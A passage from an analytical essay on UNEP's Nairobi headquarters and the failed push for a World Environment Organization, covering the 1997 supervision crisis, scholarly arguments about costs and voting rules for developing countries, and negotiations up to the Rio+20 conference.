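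UNEP's worst crisis came in the mid-1990s, under Elizabeth Dowdeswell of Canada. Bauer reports that donors had lost confidence in UNEP and that long-serving staff were critical of her leadership. UNEP recovered much of its standing under her successor, Klaus Töpfer, a former German environment minister, while its headquarters stayed in Nairobi. Governments had also created rivals for UNEP after the 1992 Earth Summit and given the climate and desertification treaties secretariats outside its control.

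Nairobi's location may still have hurt UNEP. A good leader may have achieved less there than in Geneva, and UNEP may have lost able recruits who did not want to move. The location may also have weakened its management. In Bauer's interviews, one official complained that Töpfer was "hardly ever in Nairobi" and so did not settle disputes between departments. The head of any UN body travels a lot, but the head of one so far from its donors probably has to travel more. Still, the WTO's weak ties with the International Labour Organization, which is also in Geneva, suggest that sharing a city does not guarantee cooperation. Money, mandate and leadership explain the changes in UNEP's fortunes much better than location does.

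### The 1997 crisis

Location and power became part of the same dispute in early 1997, when donors tried to change how governments supervised UNEP. The United States complained that UNEP lacked focus and had a disjointed programme. Dowdeswell replied that UNEP's critics were condemning it to a slow death by underfunding it. By then UNEP's budget was less than half what it had been at the start of the decade.

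Dowdeswell had earlier proposed a small executive board of environment ministers, at the insistence of industrialized countries. T. P. Sreenivasan, India's ambassador and the chairman of the Committee of Permanent Representatives, set out the Southern objections in G-77's *Nairobi should remain as center of U.N. environmental activities*. He said that developing countries had rejected the board unanimously, for two reasons:

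- A small board would give most members of the Governing Council no say in running UNEP between its sessions.
- The board would meet in different parts of the world, alongside major conferences, whereas the existing committee met in Nairobi.

Sreenivasan described the choice as one between a democratic system and "an exclusive club". This was a fair criticism of the board, but in practice the committee he chaired was not open to everyone either, because it favoured countries that could afford an embassy in Kenya. He and the other ambassadors also stood to lose influence. Down To Earth's *Mixed results* described the quarrel as being over whether officials based in Nairobi or ministries in national capitals should govern UNEP.

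The Governing Council met in Nairobi from 27 January. It agreed on a budget and on a declaration that UNEP was the UN's leading environmental authority, but not on who should supervise UNEP. The United States backed a high-level committee that would have reduced the role of the permanent representatives, according to The Irish Times' *UNEP meeting suspended*. The session broke up late on 7 February, and the United Nations' *Governing Council of UNEP Suspends Nineteenth Session* (1997) quotes Dowdeswell calling it "a sad night for the environment". The United States, Britain and Spain said they would withhold their contributions.

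Britain's account of the breakdown differs from India's. The environment secretary, John Gummer, told Parliament that the Council's president had made satisfactory proposals with wide support from developed and developing countries, but that some members of the Committee of Permanent Representatives had resisted them (Hansard (1997)). The two accounts may describe different texts, since Sreenivasan was writing about Dowdeswell's board and Gummer about a later compromise by the president, who came from Venezuela. But Gummer's account suggests that some Southern environment ministers were more willing to accept a ministerial committee than their governments' ambassadors in Nairobi.

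Officials from 34 countries met in Geneva on 21 March to try to resolve the dispute, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 February 1999* (1999). The Council resumed in Nairobi on 3 April and reached a settlement the next day.

| Subject | What donors had sought | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A small group of ministers | A committee of 36 ministers and senior officials, elected for two years |
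| Place | Meetings around the world, under the earlier board proposal | Meetings at UNEP's headquarters at least once a year |
| Ambassadors in Nairobi | A smaller role | Four meetings a year and a wider mandate to review UNEP's work |

Sid Ali Ketrandji, the Algerian ambassador who chaired the G77's Nairobi chapter, called the proposal "take-or-leave-it" and said that rich countries had given the impression of using their money to impose their views. G-77's *Third World countries cry foul over UNEP* still reports that he considered the final compromise acceptable to all. Donors got their committee, but the G77 kept it in Nairobi and won stronger powers for the ambassadors.

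After the Council had adopted the decision, the United States pressed for one more change, to make the committee's mandate cover "reform" as well as policy. Russia demanded a vote on whether to reopen the text, and the Council agreed by 26 votes to one, with four abstentions, according to UNEP's *Proceedings of the Governing Council at its Nineteenth Session* (1997). It then accepted the American wording by consensus. Most developing countries present must therefore have voted to reopen the text or abstained, so few of them were still prepared to resist.

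A few years later, the global forum of environment ministers that Töpfer promoted began meeting outside Nairobi, in Malmö in Sweden, Cartagena in Colombia, Jeju in South Korea and Dubai. These meetings gave UNEP more political attention, and its headquarters stayed in Nairobi. The fear that Nairobi would lose its place if ministers met elsewhere turned out to be exaggerated.

### Why a new organization put the seat at risk

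A plan to replace UNEP threatened Nairobi more than a travelling committee did. The 1972 resolution settled the location of the existing secretariat, but governments would have had to choose a location again for a new specialized agency. Kenya could have lost that contest, especially to Geneva, which already hosted the WTO, the WHO and several environmental secretariats.

Some proposals gave Kenya good reason to worry. Esty's "virtual" organization would have had little need for a large headquarters, and the obvious place for Ruggiero's organization was near the WTO. France and the EU tried to address this concern by proposing that a UNEO grow out of UNEP and stay in Nairobi.

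That promise could not settle everything, because an organization can keep its official seat in one city and do its important work elsewhere. UNEP's division for technology, industry and economics was in Paris, and Bauer found that it had a special status and its own culture. Most of the treaties that UNEP administers had secretariats in Europe or North America. Kenya therefore had an interest in where the staff, meetings and decisions were, as well as in the official seat.

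At Rio+20, governments promised to "progressively consolidate headquarters functions in Nairobi". They set no deadline and did not define a headquarters function. In the same sentence, they promised to strengthen UNEP's regional presence, which would put more staff outside Nairobi. UNEP still has an office in Paris. The promise did not apply to treaty secretariats, because the members of each treaty decide where to put its secretariat.

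The seat gave Kenya and its neighbours a reason to resist some reforms, but they could still support a stronger UNEP. Before Rio+20, African governments supported turning UNEP into a specialized agency as long as it stayed in Nairobi. For them, a stronger organization in Kenya would have been better than either the existing programme or a new body in Geneva.

### The draft that Mexico withdrew in 2025

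At the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, Mexico proposed a resolution on strengthening UNEP's headquarters in Nairobi. Mexico had competed with Nairobi to host UNEP in 1972. It was now arguing for a stronger UN presence in the South, although it had left the G77, the South's main coalition, in the 1990s.

Down To Earth's *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters* (2025) reports that the draft resolution invited states to consider placing the secretariats of future environmental treaties in Nairobi and holding their negotiations there. Many delegates from developing countries considered the draft one of the session's most important proposals. Ken Mwathe of the conservation group BirdLife International argued that bringing the scattered secretariats together would save money, reduce travel and make them easier to coordinate.

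The magazine also reported that the Assembly had dropped the draft "without providing an explanation". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does give one. Mexico withdrew the draft on 10 December after delegations had raised several objections:

- Some rejected the basic idea of making Nairobi the global centre for environmental decisions, and wanted UNEP to become more efficient first.
- Others opposed a passage about moving existing treaty secretariats to Nairobi, because of the cost and the loss of experienced staff.
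- Some wanted Kenya to extend UN privileges and immunities to the spouses and dependants of all UN staff, including those in same-sex couples.

Mexico then submitted a new version. Switzerland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Britain, Qatar and the EU complained that there was too little time to negotiate it. On 12 December Mexico withdrew this version too, but reserved the right to try again. Kenya asked governments to keep the subject open.

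Switzerland had an obvious interest in the outcome, since Geneva hosts the secretariats for hazardous waste, mercury and trade in endangered species. But Saudi Arabia and Qatar belong to the G77, so this was not simply the North protecting its own cities. Their stated complaint was about procedure, and it is hard to tell whether they also disliked the proposal itself.

To address the problem Ivanova had identified, delegates discussed asking every country to join the Committee of Permanent Representatives and consider opening a mission in Nairobi. This might have helped poor countries more than moving secretariats, provided somebody helped them pay for the missions. Without more missions, new treaty offices in Nairobi would mean more meetings in a city where most governments have no permanent diplomats.

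Two other statements in the magazine's report are wrong. UN-Habitat, the programme for cities and housing, also has its headquarters in Nairobi, so UNEP is not the only UN body based in a developing country. The Assembly's next session, at which Mexico could present its draft again, is in December 2027, not December 2026.

### Cost-cutting brings more UN work to Nairobi

The UN has begun to move staff to Nairobi for a different reason, to save money. In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative, a programme of cuts and reorganization prompted by a severe shortage of money. It encourages UN bodies to move work from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities. UNICEF, the UN Population Fund and UN Women have all planned to transfer some of their headquarters work to Nairobi, and the General Assembly has approved larger conference facilities there.

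These moves could reduce UNEP's old isolation. More governments may decide a mission in Nairobi is worth the expense if their diplomats can deal with several large UN bodies there, and UNEP's staff will have more colleagues nearby to coordinate with. The benefit to environmental policy is less certain, because the transfers concern children, population and women's rights, and give UNEP no new powers or income.

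Kenya won the right to host UNEP in 1972 by arguing that a fair UN would not keep all its headquarters in rich countries. Half a century later, the UN is moving more jobs to Nairobi to avoid high rents and salaries in New York and Geneva than it had moved for years in response to that argument.

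## Would a stronger organization have helped or harmed the South?

Scholars disagreed about whether developing countries were right to be wary of a World Environment Organization (WEO). Frank Biermann, a German political scientist, argued that a WEO would benefit the South in particular. Adil Najam thought the problem was broken promises, which a new organization would not fix. Calestous Juma, a Kenyan who had run the secretariat of the biodiversity treaty, expected it to add bureaucracy. Sebastian Oberthür and Thomas Gehring, also German political scientists, doubted that any realistic WEO would improve environmental policy.

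A WEO could probably have saved small governments some time and money, and suitable voting rules would have protected them. It would not by itself have produced the finance the South wanted. With the power to punish, it could have left some developing countries worse off.

### Would one organization cost less to deal with?

By 2006 governments had signed more than 500 environmental agreements, according to *Global Environmental Governance* (Najam, Papa and Taiyab, 2006). Many are regional, so no country has to deal with all of them. But each of the main treaties has its own conferences, working groups and reporting forms, and their secretariats are in Bonn, Montreal, Geneva and other cities. A small environment ministry that sends its few experts to negotiate has fewer people at home to carry out what they agree to.

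Biermann thought one organization would reduce this burden. In *Reforming Global Environmental Governance*, he proposed that committees of a UNEO's general assembly negotiate new treaties, and that countries use common reports for several treaties instead of writing a separate one for each.

Some evidence suggests that travel affects who takes part. *Which countries send more delegates to climate change conferences?* found that distance strongly discouraged attendance, while money mattered only up to a point. A permanent headquarters would therefore have helped countries that were nearby or had an embassy there more than others, and most governments have no mission in Nairobi.

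Governments can also make some of these savings without a WEO. Najam and colleagues cited a rough estimate that holding the conferences of seven biodiversity treaties one after another could save more than $50 million. The three main treaties on chemicals and hazardous waste now share a secretariat and have held their conferences back to back since 2013, although members of one treaty delayed the plan in 2005 because they wanted more detail on money and administration. Common reporting has been harder. Attempts to combine reports on biodiversity had made slow progress by 2006, and it was unclear whether they saved countries any work.

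Juma (2000), in *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance*, warned that a new organization would be expensive and divisive, and would add a layer of bureaucracy without replacing the existing ones. Biermann and Simonis wanted to avoid this by dissolving UNEP, the Commission on Sustainable Development and the Global Environment Facility into the new body, and bringing in the larger treaty secretariats. This would have met Juma's objection in principle, but each treaty's members would have had to agree to the move, and the countries that hosted the secretariats would have had reason to object. Najam and colleagues observed that adding to the UN system had been easy, whereas changing existing organizations was "next to impossible". Juma's warning would therefore probably have proved more accurate, at least in a WEO's early years, when a poor country might have had one more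 assembly to attend and no fewer treaty meetings.

### Bargaining strength and voting rules

Biermann (2002) argued more broadly in *Strengthening Green Global Governance in a Disparate World Society* that a WEO would give developing countries a high-level forum in which to combine their bargaining power against the major industrialized countries. It would also help them win support for environmental programmes in regions that economic globalization had bypassed, and give campaign groups a formal role that better balanced Northern and Southern views.

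The G77 already bargained as a group throughout the UN, so a stronger organization would have helped it by letting it bargain in one place, at a higher level and on several subjects at once. But this would also have made it harder to keep the group united. Oil exporters and small island states can agree to ask for more money for training, but they would find it harder to agree on a package that includes limits on fossil fuels.

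The WTO shows that a single strong forum does not give its members equal influence. It makes decisions by consensus, so in principle even the smallest member can block one. But Håkan Nordström, a Swedish trade economist who had worked in the WTO secretariat, wrote in 2005 that influence there depended on "analytical and networking capacity", and that the poorest countries were not equipped to build a consensus, as openDemocracy reported. A WEO would have needed to pay for advisers and training to avoid the same problem.

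Having many institutions can even help small countries. Najam and colleagues pointed out that centralization might reduce their ability to influence the global agenda. A government that cannot interest one body in its problem can try another, and if one institution weakens, the others can continue working.

Biermann's argument is stronger on voting rules. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, calculated that voting power at the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs rich ones, relative to the size of their economies. High-income countries hold 70 percent of the votes. One vote per country would have left donors free to withhold money. The ozone fund's double majority, which Biermann and Simonis wanted to copy, would have let the North and the South block each other.

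They also considered a finer division into four groups: Western industrialized countries, newly industrialized countries, other developing countries and the least developed. A decision would need a majority in each. This would have protected Malawi from Brazil as well as from Germany, but it would also have let any of the four groups block a decision.

The organization would have needed a way to sort countries into industrialized and developing groups. Under the ozone treaty, a developing country that used more than 300 grams of CFCs per person a year counted as industrialized and had to meet stricter limits. No single measure like this would work for an organization that dealt with forests, chemicals and fish. Biermann and Simonis suggested letting countries choose their own group, although they expected those that joined the OECD to accept the industrialized countries' duties. Rich members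 of the G77 outside the OECD, such as Singapore, could have stayed in the developing group.

*When international organizations bargain* (Bayer et al., 2015) examined whether an organization's rules affect the deals that poor countries get. It analyzed how governments and international organizations shared the funding of 2,257 GEF projects between 1991 and 2011. Bayer and colleagues expected the World Bank, where rich countries have more votes, to get better terms from economically weak governments than from strong ones. They expected a government's economic power to matter less in most UN agencies, where members are more equal. The results indicated that the type of organization and the strength of the state must be considered together. The study covered project funding, not treaty negotiations, but it gives some support to the view that the South was right to care about voting rules.

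### Would it have made governments keep their promises?

Najam's objection applies even to a WEO with perfect voting rules. He and his colleagues blamed the failure of coordination on governments, the "owners" of the institutions, as well as on the institutions themselves, because the same governments belong to UNEP and to the organizations it was supposed to coordinate. In 1972 governments rejected a powerful environment agency because of its cost, its possible effect on sovereignty and the opposition of existing UN agencies. They then told UNEP to coordinate those agencies without giving it the money or political backing to do so.

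The same governments would have controlled a World Environment Organization (WEO). A new treaty and a larger secretariat would not have changed any reasons Northern governments had for withholding the finance they had promised at Rio, or Southern governments had for not enforcing their own environmental laws. Najam and his colleagues favored practical improvements to the existing system, and thought a single "super-organization" was dangerous because its failure could damage everything at once.

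In *Designing a New Architecture for Global Environmental Governance*, a paper for the 2002 Johannesburg summit, Gemmill, Ivanova and Chee agreed about the broken promises and thought that rich countries' neglect of finance and technology had left developing countries disillusioned. But they concluded that governments needed a better forum, because political will and cooperation depend partly on having somewhere to bargain with good information. Chee Yoke Ling worked for the Third World Network, so this was not only a Northern view. The three wanted governments to begin with a long consultation and leave the structure until later.

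The ozone fund provides evidence for both positions. Governments created it without a WEO once they wanted an agreement badly enough, as Najam would expect. But the fund's rules helped donors and recipients trust each other, so an institution's design can affect whether governments keep a bargain.

Biermann and Simonis proposed charges that would raise money automatically, such as a small tax on air tickets or currency trading, so that the new organization would not depend on donors' yearly budgets. They admitted that governments could introduce either the charges or a WEO without the other. In 2006 France and several other countries began to tax air tickets to help pay for treating HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries. This showed that such a tax was workable, but the money went to health, and raising it did not require a world organization with broad powers.

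### Could it be realistic, significant and beneficial?

Oberthür and Gehring (2004), in *Reforming International Environmental Governance*, argued that no WEO could be realistic, significant and beneficial at the same time. They denied that an organization is naturally stronger than a treaty with a small secretariat. Members of the ozone treaty, for example, can tighten its limits by a qualified majority vote, while many large organizations need consensus. The WTO's strength comes from its procedure for settling disputes, not from its secretariat. A reform therefore matters only if it changes how governments make decisions or which subjects they negotiate together.

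They compared three models of a WEO. The last column below adds what each would probably have meant for developing countries.

| Model | What would change | Their verdict | Likely effect on developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Treaties share a roof and some services but keep their own rules | Realistic but largely symbolic | Small savings and little new risk |
| WTO | Governments negotiate on many environmental subjects in one round | Significant but mostly harmful | More to bargain with, but too much for small delegations |
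| European Union | Majority votes and strong supervision, with no choice about which decisions to accept | Possibly beneficial but "grossly utopian" | Good or bad, depending on who holds the votes |

They had two main reasons for rejecting the WTO model. Trade rounds succeed because countries want different things, so one can give way on cars in return for a gain on textiles. In environmental talks, the United States was reluctant on most of the major subjects, so it would have gained little from combining them. Trade negotiators can also shut a country out of their markets, but nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a healthier ozone layer, so it would have made no sense to threaten to damage the ozone layer unless the United States cut its carbon emissions.

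Large negotiations are also slow. The trade round that created the WTO took about eight years, and the UN conference on the law of the sea took nine. A small country would have struggled to follow every part of talks on that scale. The same concern applies to Stakeholder Forum's *Clustering Climate Conventions* (2025), which proposed grouping the climate convention with the ozone treaties. Sharing offices would do little harm, but if governments negotiated both subjects together, a dispute over fossil fuels might delay money for new refrigerants.

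Oberthür and Gehring saw no reason to expect new money under any of the models. They saw no reason, for example, why donors would pay more just because the ozone treaty had merged with the climate treaty. Rich EU members support poorer ones partly because they benefit from a shared market, and a WEO would have offered no comparable benefit. They also noted that withdrawing aid as a punishment affects only an organization's poorer members and makes them less willing to cooperate.

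This argument is strong against joint negotiating rounds and against expecting a WEO to finance the South. It is weaker against a modest WEO, because savings that hardly affect the global environment can still matter a good deal to a small ministry. Oberthür and Gehring judged the proposals by their effect on environmental policy as a whole and focused less on how North and South would share the costs and benefits.

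Oberthür and Gehring may also have been too quick to dismiss larger reforms. *Environmental policy integration and the architecture of global environmental governance*, co-written by Biermann, concluded that turning UNEP into a specialized agency and streamlining other bodies had the most potential in the longer term and was not unrealistic. The retired UNEP official Dahl (2021) took up the idea again in *Towards a Global Environment Agency*, and Stakeholder Forum's *Present Ideas on Governance for the Environment and Sustainable Development* (2026) describes a campaign that would move step by step from better climate conferences to reform of the UN Charter. But governments have so far given Oberthür and Gehring little reason to change their minds.

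### A body that pays for restraint

Whalley and Zissimos proposed a WEO that would instead arrange payments to countries that protect something the rest of the world values. Oberthür and Gehring's point about trade-offs is less of a problem for this proposal. The two sides can make a deal without wanting different environmental policies if one wants a forest to remain standing and the other wants money.

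The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. When a landowner clears a forest, people elsewhere lose wildlife and suffer from the added carbon dioxide, but the owner does not bear those losses. Economists call this an externality. Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could solve such a problem by bargaining, for example by paying the owner not to clear the forest, provided it was clear who had the right to do what. He was thinking of small disputes in which few people had to agree, such as one over sparks from a railway engine setting fire to a farmer's field.

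Whalley and Zissimos wanted a WEO to make the same kind of bargain possible between countries. A deal would work roughly as follows:

1. WEO staff estimate how much the forest is worth to people abroad, then bring its owner together with those who might pay.
2. The two sides agree on a price and a target that someone can check, such as keeping a certain share of the land under forest for 20 or 40 years.
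3. The buyers deposit the money with the WEO.
4. WEO staff check whether the owner has met the target. A system of appeals deals with disagreements.
5. The WEO pays the owner, or returns the money to the buyers if the owner has missed the target.

Holding the money on deposit protects both sides of a 40-year agreement. If Brazil received everything at the start, it could later ask for more, and if the buyers promised to pay only at the end, Brazil could not be sure that they would. However, a government that needs money now would probably want yearly instalments.

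Getting all the beneficiaries to pay is harder. If Germany pays to save a forest, Japan benefits too, so each has a reason to wait for the other, a problem economists call free riding. Whalley and Zissimos wanted the WEO to negotiate with many countries at once and combine several deals in a package, which would make it harder for any of them to avoid paying.

Ecuador's experience shows how serious free riding can be. In 2007 it offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. The UN managed a trust fund to hold the money safely, but few countries wanted to pay. By 2013 the fund had received only about $13 million, and Ecuador abandoned the plan.

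Deals can succeed when one buyer is willing to pay most of the cost. Norway has given more than $1 billion to Brazil's Amazon Fund, set up in 2008, in return for lower deforestation. New payments stopped in 2019 after Brazil's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and the fund restarted in 2023 under a new president. In November 2025 Brazil launched a much larger fund to pay countries for each hectare of tropical forest they keep. At the launch, governments promised about $6.7 billion of the $25 billion Brazil wanted from them. These efforts show that payments for forests can work without a WEO, but buyers are still scarce.

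### How a penalty changes the bargain

In an invented example, clearing a forest is worth 100 to the country that owns it, and keeping it is worth 40 to each of four rich states, or 160 in total. If the rich states together paid the owner between 100 and 160 to keep the forest, both sides would be better off than if the owner cleared it.

| Situation | Least the owner will accept | Most the rich states will pay | Can they agree? |
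|---|---|---|---|
| All four states pay | 100 | 160 | Yes |
| One state refuses | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| Two states refuse | 100 | 80 | No |
| All four pay, and clearing brings a penalty of 70 | 30 | 160 | Yes, possibly for much less |
| Only one pays, and clearing brings a penalty of 70 | 30 | 40 | Yes |

Without a penalty, the deal still holds if one state refuses, but not if two do. Each state is tempted to refuse, since it still gets a benefit worth 40 if the others save the forest. If all four refuse for this reason, the owner clears the forest, even though the rich states together lose more than the owner gains.

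Now suppose the WEO can impose a penalty of 70 on the owner for clearing the forest. Clearing it is then worth only 30, so the owner's minimum price falls from 100 to 30. An agreement becomes much easier to reach because a single rich state could pay for it.

The penalty makes the forest safer but may leave the owner worse off. If the two sides settle halfway between the lowest and highest possible prices, the owner receives 130 without the penalty and 95 with it. Before the WEO existed, the owner would have earned 100 by clearing the forest. The deal would benefit everyone without the penalty, but with it the owner pays part of the cost of protecting the forest for others. If the penalty were above 100, the rich states could get the forest protected for nothing.

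Whalley and Zissimos did not propose a penalty like this for a country that had made no promise. The weakest of their three versions of a WEO would only have helped with deals, checked the results and held the money. The strongest could also have coordinated action against countries that broke international agreements, and they suggested that joint penalties might be fairer than American sanctions imposed alone. But they expected the WEO to grow from the weak version towards the strong one, so a government could reasonably worry that it would join a weak organization and later find itself in a strong one. In one place they described membership as free of formal obligations, but in another they wanted members to promise to uphold all of the WEO's decisions.

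### Forests and species as bargaining power

Developing countries are in a stronger position in environmental negotiations than they were in most trade talks, because they hold many of the forests and species that other countries want to protect. Whalley and Zissimos thought that a WEO should accept this control as the basis for deals. Some in the North regarded tropical forests as a common asset of humanity and claimed a right to block timber imports until exporters protected their forests. A WEO that paid the owners would in effect have settled that argument in the South's favour.

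Whalley and Zissimos also expected developing countries to earn much more by bargaining together. In the example above, the rich states might offer barely 100 if several owners competed for limited funds, but owners who refused to undercut each other could ask for closer to 160. Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which have the three largest areas of tropical rainforest, formed an alliance in 2022 to gain this kind of bargaining power.

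Whalley and Zissimos nevertheless expected developing countries to be cautious at first, for several reasons:

- A WEO might become another source of pressure, like the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO.
- The proposal concerned global problems, which mattered most to the North. Many developing countries wanted technology and direct help with local problems instead.
- The payments might be too small to make much difference to development, while the commitments slowed growth.
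- Agreeing to bargain might look like giving up their claim that the North owed them compensation in any case.
- Earlier "debt-for-nature swaps", in which creditors reduced a country's debt in return for conservation, had struck many Southern governments as a way of exploiting their financial weakness.

Whalley and Zissimos also claimed that the GEF gave votes in return for money, much like the World Bank. This was misleading by the time they wrote, since the 1994 reform had let developing countries block GEF decisions, although the suspicion remained.

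A government in the South may also sell a promise to protect a forest where farmers and indigenous peoples live, and then remove them by force. If the payments went to the national treasury, the people who had to stop farming might receive nothing. Whalley and Zissimos recognized that such people often have claims to the land and wanted a WEO to help clarify them, but they left domestic opposition mainly to each country's own politics.

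Bargaining power is also very uneven. Brazil could sell the protection of an enormous forest, and might do even better by threatening to clear more of it. Niger and the Maldives have little to offer in such a market, although drought and rising seas threaten them severely. They had more to gain from what Biermann emphasized, such as fewer separate reports and a vote that larger countries could not ignore.

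## Who stopped the World Environment Organization?

Governments negotiate environmental reform at the UN by consensus, so they never voted on whether to create a World Environment Organization (WEO). A proposal usually fails when enough governments object and its supporters stop insisting. Between 1997 and 2012 the objections came from both North and South. The United States opposed a new agency to the end, along with Canada, Japan and Russia. Brazil, China and India had their own doubts, and the G77 never backed the African governments that wanted one. The EU also wanted a new agency but never tried to set one up without the other governments.

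### Early attempts in New York and Cartagena

In June 1997, the leaders of Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa proposed an umbrella organization for the environment. Helmut Kohl presented it in a speech in New York, where governments were meeting to review progress since the Earth Summit, but the proposal made little progress after that. Less than three months earlier, governments had settled their quarrel over who should supervise UNEP, and many developing countries were more worried about falling aid. The four leaders had not explained what powers the organization would have or who would pay for it. Brazil and South Africa had acted on their own behalf, and the G77 did not take up the idea. In the closing document, governments reaffirmed UNEP's existing role and left the proposal out.

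Governments took smaller steps instead. In 1999 the General Assembly approved the yearly forum of environment ministers and the Environment Management Group, a committee in which UN bodies coordinate their environmental work, but neither could give orders to another organization.

In 2001 UNEP's Governing Council asked ministers to reconsider the problem. They considered a specialized agency but soon concentrated on improving UNEP. They finished in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 2002. Compulsory dues had little support from either North or South, so the ministers agreed on a voluntary scale of contributions. They could not agree on whether to give every UN member a seat on the Governing Council. At the Johannesburg summit later that year, governments passed this "important but complex issue" to the General Assembly. Simon counted several failed attempts to settle it before 2011.

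Universal membership would have cost little and given poor countries more of a voice, yet governments took ten more years to agree on it, so fear of a powerful new organization was probably not the only obstacle to reform.

### The French campaign

President Jacques Chirac of France became the best-known supporter of a WEO. In Johannesburg in 2002, he called for one, and the following year he proposed a UN Environment Organization (UNEO) to the General Assembly. The EU adopted the idea, and the campaign peaked at the Paris conference of February 2007.

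The 46 governments that supported the Paris Call were less than a quarter of the UN's members. About 25 of them or their allies then formed a "Group of Friends" of the UNEO, which included developed and developing countries but never became a united bloc. The group stopped working after Chirac left office in May. Swart (2008) wrote in *Will a Resolution to Strengthen Environmental Activities?* that some 50 countries from all regions had supported France, but that neither Nicolas Sarkozy's new government nor the EU was still pushing hard.

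France had also offered no money or staff for the organization it wanted, so governments that suspected the North of creating new duties without paying for them had no reason to change their minds.

### Three years in the General Assembly

While France was gathering supporters, the ambassadors of Mexico and Switzerland were leading consultations among all UN members. In June 2007 they published a paper with seven groups of options, on subjects from science to finance. The UN General Assembly's *Environmental Governance* collects replies that governments gave that September:

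- **The EU** supported most of the options and wanted negotiations on a larger reform to start within about a year. It favoured a UNEO in Nairobi with "stable, adequate and predictable" funding.
- **China** wanted a more capable UNEP but thought a UNEO needed more study. It complained that the paper offered no real solution on finance or training for developing countries.
- **Iran** insisted that governments could agree on any of the seven groups only once they had agreed on all of them. It also objected that the paper mentioned common but differentiated responsibilities only once.
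- **New Zealand** was "sceptical" about a UNEO and preferred gradual reform.
- **Mexico's environment ministry** thought that appeals for better coordination had failed. It wanted UNEP to lead groups of related treaties.

In May 2008 the two ambassadors presented a draft resolution that contained modest improvements and left any upgrade of UNEP to later talks. It did not ask governments to approve a UNEO. After hearing objections, they weakened the draft further in July by replacing "request" with "invite" in passages addressed to the environmental treaties and turning a proposed research strategy into an "overview".

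Governments went through the draft on 30 October. According to Swart, the G77 and the United States surprised many people by wanting to delete some of the same passages, though for different reasons. The G77 wanted more attention and money for development, while the United States wanted a cheaper and more efficient UN.

One sentence in the draft called for "sufficient, timely, predictable, new and additional resources". The United States wanted to keep only the word "sufficient". Japan wanted to remove "new and additional", and France, speaking for the EU, preferred "adequate funding". The G77 wanted to keep every adjective and add technology transfer. The EU was offering developing countries a new organization while resisting the wording on funding that they wanted most.

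The G77 was also slow to negotiate. It had made only general comments for the first two years, and its representative had no mandate to discuss the last part of the draft, so the delegates cancelled their afternoon session. One observer suspected that both the G77 and the United States would be happy to end the talks without a resolution, although the G77 said it wanted one.

The ambassadors gave up in February 2009 and asked environment ministers to take over. Governments had failed to agree on a text that would not have created an organization, required dues or given anyone power over a treaty. Opposition to a United Nations Environment Organization (UNEO) therefore can't explain the failure by itself.

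### Kenya helps to draw up the options

Environment ministers continued the discussion in two rounds of talks, which Kenya co-chaired first with Italy and then with Finland. In the first round, which began in Belgrade in June 2009, they identified what the system as a whole should do, such as provide scientific advice and help poorer countries carry out treaties. They hoped to agree on these tasks before arguing about which institution should perform them.

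The second round took place in Nairobi and near Helsinki in July and November 2010, with delegates from nearly 60 countries. They listed five possible reforms:

1. strengthen UNEP
2. create an umbrella organization for sustainable development
3. create a specialized agency such as a WEO
4. reform the UN's Economic and Social Council and its Commission on Sustainable Development
5. streamline the existing bodies

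The ministers thought the first, third and fifth of these could strengthen environmental work, and left the other two to the wider debate on sustainable development. They did not choose between strengthening UNEP and replacing it.

Kenya had a clear interest in a stronger organization in Nairobi, and other African governments came to share its position. In October 2011 they agreed on a common statement for the Rio+20 conference calling for UNEP to become a specialized institution based in Nairobi, so the largest regional group in the G77 now agreed with the EU.

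### Who wanted what before Rio+20

Most other large developing countries did not agree. The 2 June draft of the United Nations' *The Future We Want* (2012) shows how this affected the talks. Negotiators put disputed wording in brackets, next to the names of those who wanted to keep or delete it.

| Subject | Positions in the draft of 2 June | What governments agreed on 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | The EU, Liechtenstein and South Korea wanted to start negotiating the treaty for a specialized agency. The United States, Canada, Japan and Russia wanted to delete this. | UNEP stays a programme, and the General Assembly should strengthen and "upgrade" it |
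| Membership | Wide support for a seat for every UN member. Norway and the United States also wanted a small executive board. | Universal membership, with no executive board |
| Money | The G77 wanted funding from the UN's regular budget as well as voluntary contributions. Mexico wanted UNEP to get a larger share of the regular budget, which Japan and Russia opposed. | "Secure, stable, adequate and increased" funding from both sources |
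| Environmental treaties | Switzerland wanted UNEP to oversee and guide them. The United States and Mexico wanted to delete this. | Members of each treaty should consider coordinating more closely |
| Inspection | The G77 wanted a promise that UNEP would not become an inspection body or introduce aid conditions, trade barriers or new costs | No such promise |

The G77 took no position on the draft's paragraph about a specialized agency. African governments were negotiating as part of the G77, which could put forward only what its members had agreed, so the preference of more than 50 African states for such an agency does not appear beside the paragraph. If the G77 had supported the paragraph, the four governments that wanted to delete it would have been opposing most UN member states.

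Another proposal was to create the high-level political forum that later replaced the Commission on Sustainable Development. It had the support of 24 developing countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, but none in Africa.

The inspection clause covered nearly everything developing countries had feared about a WEO. The United States wanted to delete the part about aid conditions and trade barriers, but it was willing to rule out an inspection body. In talks on the new forum, the G77, Russia and the United States all opposed a "strong periodic review" of what countries were doing, while the EU, Norway and Switzerland supported one. Despite their differences over aid, the United States and much of the South shared an interest in avoiding a body that could judge their policies.

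Press reports disagreed about what the EU wanted. Dialogue Earth's *Weak agreement expected at Rio+20* reported that the United States and the EU both opposed making UNEP a specialized agency. This was wrong about the EU, which the draft lists as a supporter. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–22 June 2012* (2012) reported that the EU and the African Group called for a UNEO throughout the negotiations, and that the United States, Canada, Japan and others opposed it.

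### The last week in Rio

Negotiators resumed work in Rio de Janeiro on 13 June, with less than half of the text settled. When the G77 suspended the green economy talks the next day, the group discussing institutions kept working but made slow progress, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 June 2012* (2012). Late on 15 June, governments asked Brazil, the host, to take over.

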